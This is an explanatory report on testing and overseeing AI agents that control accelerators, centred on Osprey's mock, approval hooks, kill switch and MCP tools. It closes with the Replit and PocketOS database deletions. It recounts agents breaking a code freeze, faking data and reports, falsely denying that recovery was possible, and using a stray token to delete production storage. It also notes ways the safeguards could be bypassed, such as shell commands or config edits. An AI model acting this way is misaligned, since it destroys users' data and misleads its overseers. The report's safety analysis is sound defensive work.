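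The mock cannot test the agent's understanding of the machine, because each channel is independent apart from the setpoint and readback pairs. Doredant and Ziemann describe a standard way to correct a beam's path, in which a script changes one steering magnet at a time and records how far the beam moves at every monitor. Inverting the resulting table, called a response matrix, gives the magnet changes needed to cancel an unwanted displacement. This works on their simulation of the CEBAF injector. On Osprey's mock, however, every monitor reads zero before and after each change, so the matrix is all zeros and has no inverse. A correct script would therefore fail on the mock, just as a script with a sign error would.

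The mock also does not simulate faults or realistic timing. Readbacks change immediately, so the mock could not have revealed the earlier error with magnet Q7, which the agent set to 109 amperes. Every reading carries the current time, so an agent never encounters a stale one. No channel has an alarm. Subscriptions do not work. A note in the code describes notifications after writes, but the code never sends any, so an agent told to wait for a change would wait indefinitely.

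### Checking that a write took effect

Osprey has three levels of write verification, and a facility can choose one for each channel:

- **None**: Osprey sends the value and doesn't wait for confirmation.
- **Callback**: Osprey waits for the EPICS server to confirm that it has processed the request. This typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds and is the default.
- **Readback**: Osprey waits for the same confirmation, then reads the channel and compares the value with the one it sent. This takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the guide recommends it for critical settings.

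The third level's name is misleading, because the EPICS connector rereads the channel it has just written, not the separate readback channel. If an agent writes 105 to the setpoint of magnet Q7, the connector reads the setpoint, finds 105 and marks the write as verified, although the actual current may still be 100. The check would catch a server that silently capped the setpoint below 105, but not a power supply that was switched off. To detect a switched-off supply, the agent has to allow time for the current to change and read the measured value itself.

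On the mock, only about 8 per cent of correct writes pass at this level, because the default tolerance is 0.1 per cent of the value and the mock adds 1 per cent noise to the reading. The default callback level has the opposite fault on the mock and passes every permitted write.

Turning down the mock's noise is a better way to get the readback check to pass than raising the tolerance. Raising the tolerance to 2 per cent would make the check pass about 95 per cent of the time, but the same setting applies in production, where it would allow an error of 2 amperes in a 100-ampere magnet.

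Both connectors return two results, `success` for sending the value and `verified` for the comparison. A write can therefore count as successful even if the comparison fails. An agent that looks only at `success` will miss the mismatch, and a trace should record both results.

### From the mock to real hardware

Osprey's documentation divides testing into three phases. Developers first test their tools on the mock. If they have written a connector, they then test it on a local simulator to confirm that its replies have the right form. Finally, they test the whole system on real hardware. One environment variable switches the automated tests from the mock to the real connector.

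In the older guide, the sample test for the first phase only requires the reading to have a value and a unit. A beam current of 150 amperes and the current of magnet Q99 would both pass. The hardware test also requires the value to lie between 0 and 500. These are reasonable checks of the software, but none of the three phases tests the agent's decisions on a simulated machine that responds to them. A facility should add such a test before the agent is allowed to write to real hardware.

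Osprey would need little new code for this. Because Doredant and Ziemann's simulation publishes EPICS channels, a facility could keep `type: epics` and enter the simulation's address in place of the real gateway. This would also test the EPICS connector, including its timeouts. The channel names would need some translating, since the simulation adds the prefix "DT:" and uses colons where the real names have full stops.

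Doredant and Ziemann also suggest a training game that would make a good test for an agent. One command randomly misaligns the focusing magnets, typically by 0.3 millimetres. Trainees then have a limited time to re-centre the beam with the steering magnets, and whoever gets its displacement below a set threshold fastest wins. A facility could time an agent in the same way, whatever order it makes its corrections in. But the simulation recalculates the beam as soon as a setting changes, so the test would not reveal whether an agent fails to wait for a magnet to respond.

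A simulation can remain useful after the agent goes live. Roussel and colleagues describe starting a digital twin at the LCLS laser from the machine's present or archived state and trying a proposed change there before applying it to the hardware. An agent's plan could go through the same check, and the operator could see the predicted result alongside the request for approval.

### Primitive simulations and test accelerators

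In January 2026, 100 people from eight US Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones met in Berkeley to discuss agents. Hellert, Abramov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for User Facilities*, report that the participants considered digital twins critical for checking an agent's actions before production, alongside read-only access by default and human approval of writes. Those working on nanoscience, biology and chemistry favoured "primitive simulations", which capture only the essential constraints of an instrument, as a practical first step. The participants put both kinds of simulation among their priorities for the next 6 to 18 months, and warned that a single prominent failure could destroy trust in agents.

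Adding constraints to the mock seems a sensible place to start. For magnet Q7, a rule that the current changes by 1 ampere per second would be enough to expose the 109-ampere error. A second rule could keep the current at zero while an interlock is active. A programmer could add both in an afternoon. Knowing which constraints are essential is harder, because a simulation built from the faults engineers already expect will not contain the ones they don't expect.

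Tennant (2026), in the Jefferson Lab position paper *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator*, calls for much more than a mock control system. The proposed digital twin would reproduce timing, faults and sensor noise as well as beam physics. Agents could then practise on events too rare or dangerous to cause deliberately, such as a quench, in which a superconducting magnet suddenly loses its superconductivity. Tennant leaves open how to keep the twin accurate as the machine changes. This matters for testing because an agent that passes on an outdated twin might fail on the real accelerator.

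Real test accelerators avoid some of these problems. In a talk at SLAC in July 2026, Hellert and colleagues argued that agents need dedicated test facilities, because production machines have little time for development and mistakes there have serious consequences. Developers could let an agent fail on a test machine without interrupting anyone's experiment. Osprey would then let them use the tested tools on other accelerators with few changes.

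The first half of the argument is strong, because real power supplies ramp, trip and drift without anyone programming them to. The second half depends on how similar the machines are. Osprey can move an agent's tools to another facility, but the new accelerator will have different magnets, channel names and faults. Success on a test machine shows that the agent can cope with real hardware in general, but the production facility would still need its own trials, starting with read-only access. Rare faults would still require a simulation, because nobody would want to quench a test machine's magnets repeatedly.

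### Agents on a simulated chemical plant

*Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language* (2024), an early accelerator study, found that the wording of the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. It tested 34 combinations of model and prompt on a tuning task, and 18 met at least one criterion for success. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in all nine runs with a prompt that presented the task as an optimisation problem, matching three established tuning algorithms. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it achieved only partial success. The models are now old, but test results still apply only to the combination of model and prompt tested, so a facility that changes either should repeat the tests.

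A more recent study, *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), measured how agents affected a whole simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. Unlike Osprey's mock, the simulation links its parts through 113 variables. If the condenser loses cooling, for example, vapour builds up, the pressure rises and a safety system may stop the plant. The plant has 22 alarms, five pairs of main and standby pumps, and 11 automatic safety functions that the agents cannot bypass.

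The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Software detected and diagnosed the fault, and a language model proposed an action, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed. They compared five ways of checking the proposal:

- no check beyond whether the plant could execute the command
- a second language model acting as a judge
- a trial run on a digital twin
- fixed rules on evidence, authority, procedures and operating limits
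- the same rules plus a prediction of the consequences

Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios, at an estimated cost of $399,000. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B and some form of checking, it stopped in 5 to 8, and the agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. The dollar figures depend on assumed prices, so the count of stops is more reliable. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, the researchers found no single action that would have prevented a stop, so the best result, 5 stops, was close to the limit for agents that take one action at a time.

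The comparison of the checks was clearest with the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. The plant stopped in 13 scenarios with no check, 7 with the fixed rules, and 15 with the language-model judge, so the judge did worse than no check. A judge can do harm by approving a bad action or by blocking a good one while the fault gets worse. This result comes from only one small model, and a stronger judge might do better, but it supports putting limits and permissions in ordinary software, as Osprey does.

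The study is less informative about digital twins. Vyas and Mercangöz used the same model for the twin and the plant so that errors in the twin would not affect the comparison. This let the twin predict the plant's response almost perfectly, which no twin of a real plant can do. A real twin might approve an action that stops the plant, or reject one that would have kept it running. The researchers could measure this effect by giving the twin slightly wrong values, such as a condenser that cools 10 per cent better than the plant's, and counting the additional stops.

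## Osprey in live use and its 2026 redesign

Osprey's best-documented live run took place at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron, which is a ring-shaped accelerator that produces X-rays for many users at once. An agent measured how some of the ring's magnets affect the size of the electron beam. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* presents the run as the first multistage experiment by a language-model agent on a working synchrotron.

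### The insertion-device experiment

The magnets are insertion devices, which make the electrons wiggle and give off X-rays. Operators tune the X-rays by changing the gap between the rows of magnets above and below the electron beam, but this can also disturb the beam. The experiment tested for hysteresis, in which the beam size at a given gap depends on whether the gap is closing or opening. Physicists make this measurement too rarely to have a ready-made program for it.

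A single typed request asked the agent to look up the smallest and largest gap of every device over the previous three days, then write a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back. At each of 30 points across the range, the script would wait 5 seconds for the device to settle, then measure the vertical beam size five times in about a second. Finally, the agent would plot beam size against gap.

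The request itself made the job safer, because it restricted each device to gaps that it had recently used.

Osprey was still plan-first at this point, but one of its steps used a reactive agent. After a small model turned "last three days" into dates, this agent searched for the right channels and could call only a fixed set of lookup functions. The ring has more than 230,000 channels, but the search database held only about 10,000 of the most important ones.

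The agent then generated and ran three scripts. The first calculated the smallest and largest gaps from archived data, the second moved the devices and recorded the beam size, and the third drew the plots. For each script, Osprey made separate model calls for an outline, a structured description of the expected results, and the code. The developers split the work because a single request can produce brittle or over-designed code. Only the second script had to write to the machine, and the facility had set Osprey to require an operator's approval for all writes.

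The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected. This is reassuring, but several mistakes would have given the same result. If a device had not moved in three days, its smallest and largest gaps would have been equal, and the script would have measured the same point repeatedly. Reading the wrong beam-size channel could also have produced a flat plot. The result does provide some evidence that the 5-second wait was long enough, because if the devices had lagged behind their setpoints, a plot against the setpoint could have shown a false loop.

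The paper estimates that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, and calls this a speedup of two orders of magnitude. That is right if five hours became three minutes, but going from three hours to five minutes would be only 36 times faster. The manual time is an estimate of how long such work typically takes, not a timed result. The measurement itself takes about an hour whether a person or the agent writes the script. If manual preparation takes five hours, the whole job would take six hours by hand and just over one hour with the agent, which is nearly six times faster.

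One successful demonstration does not show how often the agent succeeds. The paper reports no repeat runs and no count of failures, and research teams are more likely to publish a run that worked. To measure reliability, the team could give the agent the same request many times, run the scripts on a simulated ring, and count the errors.

### What an auditor could learn from the saved files

Each run leaves logs, structured results, figures and Jupyter notebooks, which store code together with its output. The paper describes these files as a complete provenance trail. They would answer some of an auditor's questions about the experiment much better than others:

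| Question | Could the saved files answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the user ask for, and what did the agent plan? | Yes, from the logs and the plan |
| Which code moved the devices? | Yes, from the notebook |
| Did the script measure 30 points in total or 30 in each direction? | Yes, from the code and the results |
| Did the devices really move as the script commanded? | Partly, but the facility's archive is a better source |
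| Which model wrote the code? | Only if the logs include the model's exact version |
| Who approved the writes, and when? | Only if the logs include the approval |
| Did the operator understand the code? | No |
| Would the agent write the same script again? | No |

The archive is valuable because it is independent of the agent. It evidently records gaps, since the agent retrieved past ones from it, so an auditor could compare the archived movements with those in the script.

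The approval is harder to reconstruct. Osprey users log in individually, which links a conversation to a person, but that person may not be the operator who approves the write. The paper does not list an approval record among the saved files. It also does not name the models that ran the experiment, although it describes a choice between locally hosted and commercial models.

The paper calls the saved files "fully reproducible". This is true of the scripts, which someone else could rerun, but reproducing the agent's decisions would also require a recording of the model's replies.

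### A replaceable agent behind the facility's own tools

In their 2026 status paper, Hellert and colleagues say they gave up the planner because commercial and open-source agents were changing within weeks, and a small facility team could not keep pace by maintaining its own. Osprey now uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a replaceable part. One setting selects the language model from more than ten providers. The facility keeps control of the operator's screen, the safety checks, the tools and the connectors.

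Hellert and colleagues add that participants at the January 2026 workshop in Berkeley recommended this approach, advising laboratories to adopt general agent frameworks and build only the facility-specific layers themselves. Their recommendation is not independent support, because Thorsten Hellert is the first author of both the workshop report and the Osprey papers.

The agent reaches Osprey's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software. A program called an MCP server gives the agent its list of tools and carries out the agent's tool calls. Other agents that support MCP can use the same server, so the facility doesn't have to rewrite its tools when it changes agents. Osprey's *MCP Servers* lists four control-system tools, which read channels, write to them, retrieve archived values and look up safety limits.

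An MCP server is also a good place for checks. *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* (2026) describes 64 MCP tools for eight optical devices. The model can reach the devices only through these tools, which can reject bad values, and it doesn't write control code. Osprey's agent has more freedom because it can also write and run Python scripts.

Facilities can add their own servers to Osprey. Osprey's *Add an MCP Server* explains how to mark each tool as one that runs freely or one that needs approval. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes the same division in a laboratory agent with more than 40 tools, where only tools that change something need the user's approval. The labels must be correct, because if a facility lets a tool run freely and the tool's code also changes a magnet, the agent can make that change without asking.

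### One magnet write, step by step

Osprey's *Architecture Overview* follows a single write through the new system. An operator asks the agent to raise the current in a horizontal corrector, a small steering magnet, by 0.5 amperes.

1. Claude Code asks a subagent, a second agent with a narrower task, to find the channel. The subagent returns `SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT`.
2. Claude Code reads the channel, gets 1.2 amperes and calculates a target of 1.7.
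3. It calls the `channel_write` tool with this channel and value. Before the call reaches the MCP server, three hooks run. A hook is a small program that can block a tool call.
4. The first hook checks the kill switch, a setting that blocks all writes when `writes_enabled` is false.
5. The second checks 1.7 against the facility's limits for the channel, including the largest permitted step.
6. The third asks the operator, "Write 1.7 A to SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT?" The operator approves.
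7. The MCP server passes the write to the connector, which checks the limits again and sends the value to the magnet's control system.
8. The agent tells the operator that the corrector is now at 1.7 amperes, 0.5 higher than before.

The repeated limits check is useful because the operator may take several minutes to answer. Suppose a colleague lowers the magnet's current from 1.2 to 0.4 amperes in the meantime. Writing 1.7 would then raise it by 1.3 amperes instead of 0.5. The second check could block that step, but it would not catch a smaller discrepancy. The operator would not notice the change either, because the approval message shows only the new value. Osprey could request approval for a change "from 1.2 to 1.7" and cancel the write if the starting value is no longer correct.

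The status paper puts the operator's approval before the limits check. Both accounts may be right, since Osprey checks the limits twice.

Hellert and colleagues promise "mandatory human approval for every hardware write" in the project's README, but approval still depends on the settings. The third hook can be set to require approval every time, let Claude decide, or skip approval. Letting Claude decide makes the model part of the check on its own actions. According to the status paper, no single misconfiguration can give the agent unmediated access to the machine. This may be true, because the kill switch and limits would still apply, but one setting is enough to remove human approval.

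Some of the agent's other tools could weaken these checks. One of them, `setup_patch`, edits Osprey's configuration files, including the one with the kill switch. A control room has little reason to give an agent this tool, and should at least require approval for each use. General coding agents also usually have a shell, which runs commands directly on the computer. The kill-switch hook covers `channel_write` and Python scripts, so a shell command might bypass it. The container's restricted network connection is another barrier, but blocking the shell as well would be safer.

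Osprey already does this for runs that start automatically, for example when a pressure reading triggers an alarm. Osprey's *Event Dispatch* explains that these runs can never use the shell or browse the web, and can use only the tools on a list the facility writes. The permanent block does not cover `channel_write`, so the facility has to leave that tool off the list, since there may be nobody present to approve a write.

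### Approving a plan, a write or a script

Approving a plan doesn't fix the exact values the agent will write, but an operator who approves writes one at a time can't see the later steps. For example, an agent might need to change three steering magnets together to shift the beam at one point in the ring. If the operator approves the first two changes and rejects the third, the beam may be off course around the whole ring. An operator who saw the whole plan could have rejected the job before it started.

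Approving each write is also impractical for long jobs, because few operators would read hundreds of approval messages carefully. If the insertion-device scan measures 30 points in each direction, it needs 60 writes per device. At about six seconds per point, each device takes about six minutes, so an hour covers at most ten devices and 600 writes, each needing approval.

For a job like this, the agent can write a script that the operator approves once. According to Osprey's *Python Execution Service*, scripts are read-only by default, and Osprey rejects a read-only script if a scan detects a write. If a script needs to write, the agent asks the operator to confirm and requests read-write mode. Osprey then checks EPICS writes against the limits while the script runs, and saves the code and output as a notebook.

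Approving a script combines some advantages of the other two methods, because a script contains both the order of the actions and the rules for choosing values. But the operator has to be able to read code, and the script may not calculate its values until it runs. Osprey could help by showing the lowest and highest values the script would send to each channel.

The guide is also not entirely clear about how Osprey enforces this approval. It says the agent asks for confirmation and that there is no separate approval interface. If the request depends on the model following an instruction, it is a weaker safeguard than a hook. The approval hook has a separate policy for each tool, so a facility can require approval for scripts too. The facility should then test the hook with a harmless script that writes to a simulated channel.

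Osprey stops any script after 600 seconds by default, so even a carefully reviewed script can fail because of a setting the operator never sees. An hour-long scan would end after ten minutes, possibly with a device halfway through its range and no code left running to return it to its original gap. A separate script for each device would probably finish in time.

### What to retest after changing the agent or model

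Hellert and colleagues conclude from a year of deployment that facilities should maintain the layers around the agent and let the agent change. This saves a lot of programming, but a new agent or model can still behave differently with the same tools.

Changing the language model does not change the hooks or tools, so the facility mainly needs to repeat its tests of the model's judgement, such as whether it finds the right channel, notices missing data and stops after an error.

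Replacing Claude Code requires more testing because Osprey's hooks depend on it. Anthropic's *hooks as approval gates* describes how Claude Code carries out the decision a hook returns, such as "ask" or "deny". Another agent might use a different format or have no hooks at all. Osprey's MCP server would still enforce the limits, but the documented kill switch and human approval would stop working until someone rebuilt them for the new agent. The EPICS connector might not help, since its code did not check the write switch as of March 2026.

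The first tests after such a change should therefore attempt one write with the kill switch on and one that the operator rejects, and confirm that neither reaches the simulated machine. Moving the kill-switch and approval checks into the MCP server would be safer still, because they would then apply to any agent that uses the server.

The same tests are worth repeating after a change to Claude Code's settings. Osprey's *Containerize a Project* explains that the container uses an account without administrator rights because Claude Code otherwise refuses to run in `bypassPermissions` mode. A facility that uses this mode needs to know whether Osprey's approval hook still stops a write.

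Tests of judgement need many repetitions, but they can be cheap. Osprey's release instructions require a round of end-to-end tests with a real language model, which takes 10 to 12 minutes and costs $1 to $2. Any failure stops the release. The 59 runs needed to look for a fault that occurs once in twenty runs would cost roughly $60 to $120 and take 10 to 12 hours. But these tests cover Osprey in general, so each facility would need to add tasks based on its own machine.

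*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) offers a useful model for such tests. In it, coding agents carry out tasks on virtual laboratory instruments, which they can reach only through MCP tools. Each run produces a record of the agent's actions along with its code, notebook and plots. In the real laboratory, the same framework prompts the experimenter to approve each write. A control room could run its old and new agents on the same simulated tasks and compare the results before using the new one on the machine.

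### What build profiles and containers keep constant

A build profile is a text file that defines one facility's version of Osprey. It specifies the model, channel database, safety limits, any extra MCP servers and settings, according to Osprey's *Build Profiles*. One command turns the profile into a working project and saves its first version in Git, a system that tracks changes to files. If the facility keeps every build, an auditor can look up which limits and approval policy applied on a given day.

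The guide's sample layout has one profile for development with the mock and another for production. The two can end up with different settings if, for example, someone changes the approval policy in only one. Osprey can also apply a short file of changes to a shared profile. Putting only the connector type and network addresses in that file would make every difference between testing and production easy to see.

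A profile can leave the exact software and model versions open. The guide's example specifies Osprey 2026.5.0 or later and a model tier called `sonnet` rather than a particular model. Two builds from this profile a few months apart could therefore have different code and a different model. Osprey also accepts exact model names, and the README recommends pinning the Osprey version because its interfaces may change.

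Facilities can also edit Osprey's instructions to the agent, including its safety rules. Osprey's *CLI Reference* explains that Osprey then stops updating the edited file, so the facility won't automatically receive later improvements. One command compares the edited file with the current original. Another, `osprey audit`, uses an AI reviewer to look for unsafe permissions and scripts. The reviewer may catch problems that people miss, but a test that attempts a forbidden write is much better evidence that Osprey blocks it.

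A container image preserves more of the software setup than a profile does, because it stores the installed copies of Claude Code, Osprey and the project. But if a commercial provider runs the language model, the image does not include it. An auditor therefore needs the image's identifier and the exact model version for each run.

The image also leaves out the records of what the agent did. Osprey keeps executed scripts, users' saved notes and call logs in a folder called `_agent_data`, which the guide recommends putting on permanent storage. The guide's quick-start command omits this storage and deletes the container when it stops, so a facility that used the command in production would lose those records with every shutdown or restart of the container.

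The Advanced Light Source runs several containers in parallel with different access rights. An agent in a container without write access to the machine cannot change it, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### The Berkeley workshop's advice on oversight

Participants at the Berkeley workshop agreed on a "co-pilot" design, in which agents recommend actions and people approve the ones with serious consequences. Hellert and colleagues report that the participants recommended read-only defaults, human approval of writes, and a strict separation of planning and execution. The participants also recommended that an agent have no more rights than the authenticated user it works for.

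The redesigned Osprey follows much of this advice, but it separates planning from execution less strictly than before. Unlike the old router, Claude Code does not have to follow a plan. It can write a plan before it starts, but the documented hooks do not check its actions against that plan. A facility could restore the separation with two containers. The agent would prepare a script in a read-only container. After an operator approved the script, a second container with write access would run that exact script.

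The participants also asked for replayable traces and for logs of everything an agent reads, changes and executes. Osprey's session log and saved scripts would help an auditor follow a run, but a full replay would also need the recorded replies from the model and the tools.

Another recommendation was to distinguish retrieved facts from model-generated text. This is particularly relevant to Osprey, whose agents can both search a facility's logbook and publish entries in it. Without clear labels, an agent could find another agent's mistaken diagnosis months later and treat it as evidence.

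The most serious structural concern in the report is skill atrophy, the loss of manual expertise as people rely on automation. The report recommends training and regular drills so that operators can still recover the machine when the automation fails. Skill atrophy would also make human approval less reliable, because an operator who no longer writes scan scripts is less likely to spot a mistake in one.

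### Early results at other facilities

The workshop participants wanted evaluations that go "beyond anecdotal wins". Osprey's published results cover very different machines but do not yet meet this standard. The status paper reports deployments at seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities. *Agentic AI as a Middle Layer for Accelerator Control* (Hellert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) names six: the Advanced Light Source, the Advanced Photon Source, SLAC, CEBAF, the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee and the BELLA laser facility in Berkeley. The seventh is probably Fermilab, near Chicago, because the status paper includes a result from there.

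Du and colleagues report that Osprey's work at the Advanced Photon Source is mostly read-only, such as finding channels and analysing archived data. The agent can also write setpoints there, and a mistake could affect every experiment because they all depend on the same beam.

At the LCLS X-ray laser, a user asked Osprey in ordinary language to tune the machine. Osprey set up a run of Xopt and Badger, two existing optimisation tools, and used records of earlier runs to choose the algorithm, the variables, their ranges and the goal. This setup can take an operator up to 15 minutes by hand. Hellert and colleagues report that the intensity of the laser pulses improved substantially, but give no figure.

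Much of that improvement may have come from the optimisation tools. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that these tools have raised pulse intensity at LCLS by 15 to 20 per cent in some cases, but that results vary widely. LCLS could measure what the agent adds by comparing runs set up by Osprey with runs set up by operators from similar starting conditions.

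Approval also works differently with an optimiser, which chooses many settings on its own once it starts. The permitted range of each variable is the most useful thing for an operator to check beforehand. Osprey takes these ranges from past runs, so it could reuse a range that no longer suits the machine.

In a diagnostic task at Fermilab, Osprey compared logbook entries, a database of machine parameters and live readings from ACNET, a control system that dates from the 1980s, according to *Accelerator Complex Evolution at Fermilab* (2026). Within minutes, Osprey found that an explanation in the logbook did not match the machine's configuration. Fermilab's experts confirmed the mismatch and Osprey's interpretation of the live readings.

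Open-ended diagnosis suits the new design. It is also relatively safe and easy to audit, because the agent only needs to read data and an expert can check the same sources. But one correct diagnosis doesn't show how often Osprey misses an outdated explanation or rejects a valid one. Fermilab could measure both error rates by testing the agent on past faults with known causes, some with the correct logbook explanation and some with an outdated one.

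## The Replit agent that deleted a production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, an online service where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, and the app was for a database of business contacts. About nine days into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. Much of the public evidence consists of the agent's own messages.

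### What happened

Lemkin described the project day by day on X. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he enjoyed it so much at first that he didn't mind spending $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. On 17 July, day 8 by TechTarget's count, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

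He had also declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should make no more changes without explicit permission. On 18 July, he wrote that the agent had deleted the production database at the end of the previous day. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts and some of the agent's replies. The agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without asking and had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

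`npm run` starts a script defined in the project's files. By convention, a script called `db:push` changes the structure of a database to match the code, and it can delete tables or columns that are no longer in the code. Its effect in Lemkin's app depends on how the project defined the script.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. This was false, and the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

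The false claim could have done lasting damage. Neon, the company that hosted Replit's databases, typically kept a history of changes for up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started over, that history might have expired before anyone checked.

Some reports also mention 4,000 fictional people in connection with the deletion. The Register describes a separate error in which the agent filled a database with these invented records.

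Lemkin carried on with the project. On 20 July, he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. Seconds later, the agent broke his freeze again.

### Three missing barriers

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He said this "should never be possible".

The deletion was possible because development and production shared one database, so the agent ran every experiment on live data. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that this arrangement had made apps simpler to change. In SaaStr's account of the incident, Lemkin says his team never imagined the two would be the same database.

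The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin says he gave the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but repeating it did not change what the agent's tools could do. Replit could have enforced the freeze through the agent's permissions, for example by limiting it to a read-only database account until Lemkin lifted the freeze. The database would then have rejected the command. Osprey's kill switch blocks writes to an accelerator in a similar way.

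Nobody had to approve the command before it ran. A request for approval would have helped only if Lemkin had understood it, and "Run `npm run db:push`?" means little to someone who doesn't program. "This will delete 1,206 executive records" would have been much clearer. Software can often work out such effects in advance by running the command on a copy of the database.

Any one of these barriers would probably have saved the data.

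### Why the agent's account is weak evidence

Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data, but the exact command, the number of records and the supposed motive come from the agent. Lemkin posted what appeared to be screenshots of its replies. The Stack pointed out that he had not published his prompts or the full sequence of events.

The agent wrote these explanations afterwards, in answer to Lemkin's questions. A language model answers such questions by producing a plausible continuation of the conversation. The conversation may contain the commands the model ran, but not the internal computation that led to them. Lemkin's wording also suggested the answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked whether the agent had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed.

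The agent sounded certain both when it correctly reported the deletion and when it was wrong about the recovery. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions, it answered 95 out of 100, a number that doesn't measure anything.

Its explanation of the cause is also puzzling. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and SaaStr's account adds that this happened after its database queries returned no results. If the queries were empty before the agent ran the command, some of the data may already have been missing. Or the agent may have looked in the wrong place. Asking it again would not reveal which, but other records could:

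| Question | The agent's answer | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Which command ran? | `npm run db:push` | Replit's log of tool calls, plus the project file that defines the script |
| Did that command delete the data? | Yes | The database's own log, or copies from just before and just after the command |
| How much was lost? | 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | A count of the records in the restored database |
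| Was a freeze in force? | Yes | The full conversation, with times |
| Was recovery possible? | No | Neon's history of changes and a test restoration |

Lemkin called the false claim about recovery a lie. Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, in which case it may have guessed. The Stack notes that Replit's public quick-start guide already said that a rollback covered database changes. A full trace would show whether the agent had looked this up before answering.

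NDTV quotes Masad promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Investigators should save the evidence before restoring the data, because a rollback also reverts the conversation with the agent, according to the same quick-start guide. They should also copy the records quickly, because Neon's history is usually limited to seven days.

### What Replit changed

Replit's most important fix was to separate the development and production databases. Replit introduced this in July 2025 as a beta for new apps and planned to move existing apps over automatically. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change only the development database. It can still read live data through a read-only copy, so a destructive command sent there would fail.

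An agent's mistake can still reach production when the user publishes a new version of the app. If the agent has deleted a column from the development database, publishing deletes it from the live one too. Thom reports that ordinary software works out the changes to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval. This adds the approval step that was missing in Lemkin's case, but a user who approves without reading the warning can still lose data.

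The separation took a long time to reach every app. Under the old system, a copied app could share a live database with the original. Replit did not shut down the last of these shared databases until June 2026, and its guide still explains how to check whether an older app uses one database for both development and production.

Replit also released a planning-only mode in September 2025, described in its *Plan Mode*. Users can discuss ideas and draw up a task list with the agent, which cannot change code or data until they select "Start building". This would have let Lemkin keep talking to the agent during his freeze. SaaStr doubts that it is a real freeze, and that seems right, because one click ends it. A team that needs a freeze to last all weekend needs a setting that only an authorised person can turn off.

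Masad said that Replit would make the agent search its documentation so that it would not make more false claims about recovery. The search has to use the current version, because rollback behavior can change. In later documentation, Replit says that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and that restoring production is a separate procedure. The agent's claim that rollback did not cover databases was wrong in July 2025, but it would fairly describe the later default.

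These protections apply to databases that Replit manages. Users can also connect an app to an outside database by saving the database's address and password in Replit. If the agent can use that password, separating Replit's own databases does not protect the outside one.

### Separate environments, one powerful token

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, already had separate environments when an agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

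The agent was working in staging, a copy of the live system used for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions in production. The agent deleted the live volume with one request, which took nine seconds.

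The volume's backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Separate environments are therefore not enough if an agent can find credentials for both. PocketOS had not given the agent the token for this task, but had left the token where the agent could read it. Before relying on a test environment, developers should search everything the agent can reach, including old settings files, for passwords and tokens that work on the live system.

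Human approval might not have helped either. The agent's request identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`, with no mention of production. An approver would also have needed the volume's name and environment.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane treats this as a confession, although the only specific rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive Git commands, and deleting storage at Railway, while arguably worse, isn't a Git command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* rightly advises caution about details from the chatbot. The deletion request is much better evidence, because Railway received it and published the same text as Crane.

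### Railway's reply

Railway disputes parts of Crane's account, including the claim that its tokens could not be restricted and that each gave full access. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including ones that work in only one environment, but accepts that Railway's instructions did not make the right choice obvious. If both descriptions of the setup are accurate, PocketOS could have avoided the problem, but Railway had made the mistake easy to make.

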